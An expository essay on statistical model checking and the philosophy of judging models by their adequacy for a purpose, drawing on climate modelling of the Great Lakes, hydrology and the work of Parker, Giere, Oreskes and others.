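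Senn pointed out in his commentary that analysts choose a model because it fits, so the error rates of the chosen model are not those of the whole procedure that led to it. Gelman and Shalizi agreed, but said they did not know how much this matters. Readers usually cannot judge either because, as Gelman notes, analysts who find problems with a model and replace it often publish only the improved version.

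*The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) gives an example of a comparison selected from survey data. A sociologist reported that 56% of the children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, with a p-value below 0.02. But this was one of several comparisons he could have made. A regression that did not pick out the most significant comparison gave a p-value of about 0.2. Even the smaller p-value would have been evidence only against equal proportions of girls, not for the biological explanation the sociologist preferred.

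Under Mayo's criterion, using the data twice is harmful only if it changes the error rates of the test. In the binomial model, the total is a sufficient statistic, so checking the order of the results does not bias the estimate. This argument supports checking a model with the data used to fit it, but it does not extend to a term that the analyst added because of what the check found.

### Fresh data and planned analyses

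New data can test a repair because they had no influence on it. In every row of the table, an estimate from a new sample would be right on average, and its 95% interval would contain the true value 95% of the time. But a term of size 1 would be significant in only 17% of new samples of the same size, and raising that to 80% would take about eight times as much data. A single non-significant replication is therefore weak evidence that the term is zero, and it is better to compare the two estimates and their intervals.

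In Gelman and Shalizi's voting study, New Yorkers in the second-lowest income group seemed much more likely to vote for John McCain in 2008 than those in the groups just above and below. The pattern was in the raw survey responses, and Gelman and Shalizi thought the natural next step was to look at other surveys. If there are no other data, the analyst can revise the model on one part of the sample and hold out the rest to check it.

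An analyst who writes down the model, the checks and the response to each failure before seeing the data can simulate the whole procedure, including the revisions. Rochon and colleagues did this for the choice between a t-test and a rank test and found that the overall error rate stayed close to 5%. Gelman and Shalizi propose similar studies of rules that use a posterior predictive check to decide whether to stop or go on to another model.

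A plan cannot cover an unexpected discovery, such as the differing slopes in the redistricting study. The researchers could have treated that finding as a hypothesis to test on later rounds of redistricting. When such a test is impossible, analysts can at least report whether the conclusion depends on the revisions. *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, a perception study that followed Gelman and Shalizi's approach, started with simple models, made them more complex and used posterior predictive checks to decide which were acceptable. Its main conclusions were generally the same in all the models tried, but the models all used the same data, so this does not rule out a pattern that arose by chance in that sample.

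## Adequacy for a purpose instead of truth

The wolfpack researchers looked for acceptable models, but a model can be acceptable for one use and not for another. The normal model of waiting times gave the right average wait but badly underestimated the chance of a long one. Several philosophers of science have therefore argued that analysts should test whether a model is good enough for a stated use, whether or not it is true.

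### Similarity in stated respects

In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, the philosopher Ronald Giere (2004) described scientists as using models to represent some aspect of the world for a purpose. A model's equations are trivially true of the idealized object they define. A scientist can be wrong only in claiming that a real object resembles the idealized one in certain respects and to a certain degree.

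One of his examples is a mass hanging from a spring. The simplest model assumes that the spring weighs nothing and that the mass bounces forever. In this model, each bounce takes 2π√(m/k) seconds, where m is the mass and k is the spring's stiffness. For half a kilogram and a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, that is 0.99 seconds. If the real spring weighs 60 grams, the true time is about 1.01 seconds, which supports the claim that the model is accurate to within 5% but not the claim that it is accurate to within 1%. The real bouncing also dies away, but neither claim is about how long it lasts.

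Giere (2002), in *How Models Are Used To Represent Physical Reality*, accepted critics' point that anything resembles anything else in some way. He concluded that the people using a model must specify, according to their interests, in which respects and to what degree it resembles its subject. A road map, for instance, resembles the land in where the roads run but not in their colour.

Scientists with different interests can also use incompatible models of the same thing. Engineers who study flow in pipes treat water as a continuous fluid. Physicists who study Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in water, treat it as a collection of molecules. Giere thought the molecular picture was better because it can in principle explain why the fluid model works, but nobody knows how to build a molecular model of a full pipe.

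Toon (2012) objected that Giere had still not captured what scientists do when they use a model to represent something. A more practical difficulty for model checking is that resemblance may not be enough. For example, a very faithful flood model cannot help a town that needs a forecast tonight if the model takes a week to run.

### Parker's definition of adequacy

Elisabeth Lloyd argued that climate models gain confirmation when their output fits observations. The philosopher Wendy Parker replied in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) that a good fit can confirm only the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Modelers know from the start that a climate model contains false assumptions, so gathering support for the claim that it is true is pointless. Saying that observations have confirmed "the model" is also risky, because users may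 then trust outputs that nobody has tested.

In 2020 Parker defined adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

A lucky forecast meets the first definition but not the second. Parker illustrates the second with a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its purpose is to predict whether water at certain places on the US coast will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use the model, following a set procedure, with working computers and in a climate like today's.

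It takes many trials to show that a model is reliable. If a model's forecasts were right for all 20 storms in a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for its success rate would be only 86%. Raising that limit to 95% would take 59 correct forecasts in a row.

To be adequate in Parker's sense, a model has to suit the target, the user, the method and the circumstances all at once. In the earlier regression, where the errors grew as x moved away from its mean, the straight-line model was adequate for judging the slope's uncertainty with robust standard errors but not with the usual ones. Accurate equations may explain nothing to a user who cannot follow them, and a delicate physical model may fail in a room that vibrates.

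Parker uses the term "fitness" for purposes that allow degrees of success. At 5 litres a mole, the ideal gas law gives a pressure that is about 2% off, so it is adequate for finding the pressure to within 5% but not to within 1%. The van der Waals equation is fitter for finding the pressure if it is also accurate to within 1%.

### How the test changes

A classical check tests the hypothesis that the model produced the data. On Parker's view, the hypothesis to test is that the model, used in a particular way, is adequate for a particular purpose. A misfit counts against that hypothesis only if it bears on the purpose.

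A Shapiro–Wilk test on 100 exponential waiting times will almost always reject the normal model. The rejection does not matter to an analyst who wants only the average. It is a warning to one who wants the chance of a wait above 5 minutes, but it does not show how large the error is. A sample of 100 would usually contain at most one wait that long, so measuring a model's error where it matters may take far more data than showing that the model is false.

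Parker also counts evidence from outside the data. A climate model whose ocean has no currents cannot show how currents will change, however well its output fits. When analysts cannot test a model on the case that concerns them, they can test it on similar ones. For example, scientists can test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor leak on other substances in other places, though success over flat ground is weak evidence that the model will work for a reactor among hills.

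A Dutch team led by Marjolijn Haasnoot combined several kinds of evidence to judge a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. The team checked whether the model correctly showed, for past years, when water in important lakes had crossed the level at which damage begins. The model also had to run fast enough to test many policies within a five-year planning programme.

### Global temperature and rain around the Great Lakes

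Global climate models divide the atmosphere, land and oceans into grid cells, often about 100 km across, and simulate the exchange of heat, air and water between them. Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard write in *Climate Models for Guiding Action* that modelers have built them mainly to estimate global quantities, such as how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. To judge a model for this purpose, they compare it with the global climate of the past century, examine its physics, vary its uncertain parameters and see whether other models agree.

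The same models are often inadequate for regional rainfall. The Great Lakes of North America affect nearby rain and snow by warming, cooling and moistening the air above them. Briley, Rood and Notaro (2021), in *Large lakes in climate models*, examined 39 models from the fifth round of an international comparison project, released in 2011. Some had no lakes, and others treated them crudely, for example as ocean or as a type of land. Most did not capture the lakes' effect on the region's climate.

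The lakes cover about 244,000 square kilometres, or 0.05% of the Earth's surface. If a model got the temperature over them wrong by 10 °C, the direct effect on the global average would be about 0.005 °C, and the planet has warmed by more than 1 °C since the late nineteenth century. The error could still spread by altering winds elsewhere. But Palmer and Stevens (2019) observe that the present generation of comprehensive models shows no sensitivity of global change to the unpredictable details of regional circulation. So the same finding can have very different consequences for the two purposes:

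| Finding | For global mean temperature | For rainfall around the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the past century's global warming | Good evidence, but not sufficient alone | Very weak evidence |
| The model has no Great Lakes | Negligible | Nearly decisive against the model |
| The lakes freeze at the wrong time of year | Of little concern | Strong evidence against the model |
| Models disagree widely about rainfall there | Of little concern | A serious warning |

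Even a model that includes the lakes may not simulate them well. Winsberg and colleagues use the term "pseudo-detail" for small features that help a model produce good large-scale results but do not represent anything reliably at their own scale. For instance, some models put wetlands along coasts that have none, to help the land and ocean parts work together. A user looking at a detailed map of the output can easily mistake such features for accurate local information.

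A good match on the quantity of interest can also mislead. Winsberg and colleagues describe a model that seemed to give good estimates of changes in runoff, the water that reaches the rivers, in the Upper Colorado basin. Its estimates agreed with those of other models only because large errors in how runoff responds to rain and to warming cancelled out.

Suppose that runoff actually rises by 2% for every 1% of extra rain and snow and falls by 6% for every degree of warming, while a model puts these effects at 1% and 4%. With 6% more rain and snow and 3 degrees of warming, runoff falls by 6%, as the model predicts. With 6% less rain and snow and the same warming, runoff falls by 30%, but the model predicts a fall of 18%. The model is adequate for the first case but not in general.

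Climate scientists have judged models this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, describes how they gave some models in the project's sixth round less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

### Other accounts of useful falsehoods

Milton Friedman made a similar argument for economics long before Parker. His "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953) argues that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, not by the realism of its assumptions. One of his examples is an expert billiards player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he plays as if he calculated angles and speeds from the laws of physics, although he does not.

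The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared this with buying a used car after only a test drive and refusing to look under the hood. The drive is good evidence of how the car runs today, but the engine is better evidence of how it will run on a mountain road. Parker also judges a model by what it achieves, but she counts how it was built as evidence, and the purposes she considers include explaining and teaching as well as predicting.

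The ecologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a manageable model of a population cannot be general, realistic and precise at once. A fishery manager may give up generality to forecast one stock, while a theorist may give up precision to learn what holds for many species. Levins compared models with different simplifications to find out whether a result depended on a particular one. He described truth as "the intersection of independent lies" because he trusted the results on which these models agreed.

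Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose five models each have a one in five chance of getting the direction of a trend wrong. All five will be wrong together about 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if a shared assumption causes the error. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that when every model in a set is false, agreement among them gives no obvious reason to believe the result. Climate models often share assumptions and even computer code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent models.

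William Wimsatt's "False Models as Means to Truer Theories" (1987) concerns models that are useful because they fail. Early geneticists could predict inheritance by assuming that exchanges between paired chromosomes happen independently along their length. If each of two neighbouring stretches has a 10% chance of an exchange, exchanges should occur in both 1% of the time. The geneticists found fewer of these double exchanges, and inferred that one exchange makes another nearby less likely. Box hoped that scientists would use residuals in this way. A misfit that would make a model inadequate for prediction can therefore make it adequate for discovering a missing cause.

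Wimsatt's false models are mostly steps toward better ones. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), defends what she calls "felicitous" falsehoods, which scientists have no plan to replace. The ideal gas law describes a gas that does not exist, but it shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature in real gases. On her view, the law contributes to understanding because its inaccuracy does not matter for that purpose.

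Bas van Fraassen set a stricter standard in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning correct about everything observable, whether or not anyone ever observes it. Such a theory may be wrong about what we cannot observe. The ideal gas law fails this standard because its predictions differ from measured pressures, but Parker would call it adequate for filling a balloon. Giere, unlike van Fraassen, allowed scientists to claim that a model resembles the world in unobservable respects, such as the arrangement of molecules.

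### Choosing a purpose to save a model

One objection to Parker's view is that an analyst can nearly always find some purpose for which a failed model is adequate. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, described this happening in hydrology. One hydrologist had suggested that if uncertain data make a performance criterion impossible to meet, modelers should change it to something "more plausible yet still acceptable". Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. Another group, working on a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, held that a model need only be adequate for complying with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate.

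Finding a new purpose for a model does not make it adequate for the original one. An engineer who finds that the gas law is 25% wrong for a pressurized tank may keep using it for balloons, but still has no model for the tank. Readers may not notice that the purpose has changed. Stating the purpose and the tolerance before the check prevents this, for the same reason that a planned analysis is more trustworthy than one revised after the analyst has seen the data.

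The stated purpose must also match the user's. The Loop Current, a warm current in the Gulf of Mexico, starts the harmful algal blooms called red tides. Global climate data represent this current well, so they may be adequate for predicting when a bloom will begin. But environmental managers want to limit a bloom's severity, which also depends on rivers, nutrients and dust from the Sahara. According to Winsberg and colleagues, the climate models omit much of this.

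Researchers also disagree about how narrowly to test a model. The Nevada group thought it wasteful to test a model in areas irrelevant to the regulations, since it might fail there and people might needlessly reject it. Oreskes and colleagues answered that success in varied tests supports the ideas behind a model, and that failures reveal its limits. Both points are sound. A misfit bears on P if its cause could also spoil P, even when the misfit concerns something else. The missing lakes are unlikely to spoil the global temperature figure. An error in how clouds respond to warming could spoil it, even though the error might show up first in some regional pattern.

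### When conditions change

A model that has served a purpose may later fail at it. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose users later compared the predictions with what happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, although models of this kind often match past data well. Typically the modelers had misunderstood the system, or something in it had changed, such as the climate.

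Small errors can also grow. If a model overstates a quantity's yearly growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, its prediction is 1% too high after ten years, which most data would not reveal. After a thousand years, the prediction is 2.7 times the true value, and a waste repository has to last much longer than that. Modelers who keep adjusting a model to fit new data may never notice such an error, because each adjustment restores the fit. Oreskes and colleagues call this "forced empirical adequacy".

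Parker's second definition at least makes the assumption explicit, since anyone who claims reliability has to state the circumstances the claim covers. It does not supply evidence about circumstances that have not occurred yet. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded in 2014 that assessments of climate models should aim lower and establish only whether a model's results are real possibilities, roughly meaning outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker answered that identifying real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet.

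Her reply saves the definition, but someone building a sea wall still needs to know which possible sea levels are likely. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* accepts that talk of possibilities may sometimes be preferable but rejects it as a general replacement for probabilities. It is also unclear why a model with false assumptions should be reliable even about what is possible. Whether the model is used to estimate probabilities or only to identify possibilities, it needs support from physical reasoning as well as from its past fit.

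### Explanation and truth

To explain something, a model seems to need at least some of the causes right. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, fitted observations well for centuries but did not explain why the planets move as they do. The runoff model with the cancelling errors could not explain why the Colorado is shrinking, even where its figures agreed with those of other models.

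Parker's view can accommodate this, because a purpose may include a condition on how the model achieves it. If the purpose is to predict an outcome for roughly the right reasons, for example, a model is adequate only if it represents the main causes well enough. Truth therefore still matters, but only for the parts of the model that explain the outcome. Tarpey's regression is adequate for predicting y but not for explaining what x does.

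A more accurate model can also explain less. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*, Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker discuss a "dilemma of growth" in climate science. Modelers add processes to make their models more complete, but as a model grows, it becomes harder to see which assumption produces which result. A simple, less accurate model may be the adequate one for understanding a single mechanism.

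### Purposes and values

People choose purposes partly because of what they care about, so judging models by purpose brings values into the assessment. Suppose a town uses a model's flood forecasts to decide whether to evacuate, and evacuating would prevent the harm. If an unwarned flood would be 20 times as bad as an evacuation, it makes sense to evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. If the flood would be only three times as bad, the threshold is 33%. A model whose probabilities are accurate around 33% but not below 10% is adequate in the second case but not in the first.

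Values determine which errors matter, but not how large the errors are. Two people who disagree about the cost of a flood can still agree on how often floods follow a 5% forecast. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, welcome this role for values and think scientific assessment has to include practical and other goals that philosophers have traditionally excluded.

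Values do become a problem when the people who build a model do not know who will use it. Winsberg and colleagues hold that developers have a duty to state what their models are and are not adequate for, and that anyone who puts a model to a new use shares that duty. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose may not be a good way to evaluate processed data sets when one group produces them and another uses them.

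A published list of the uses a model has been tested for would help, although it could not cover uses nobody had thought of. It would have saved Briley and colleagues much of the two years they spent finding out how climate models treat the Great Lakes. People planning for the region's future climate were surprised to learn that some of the models did not include the lakes.
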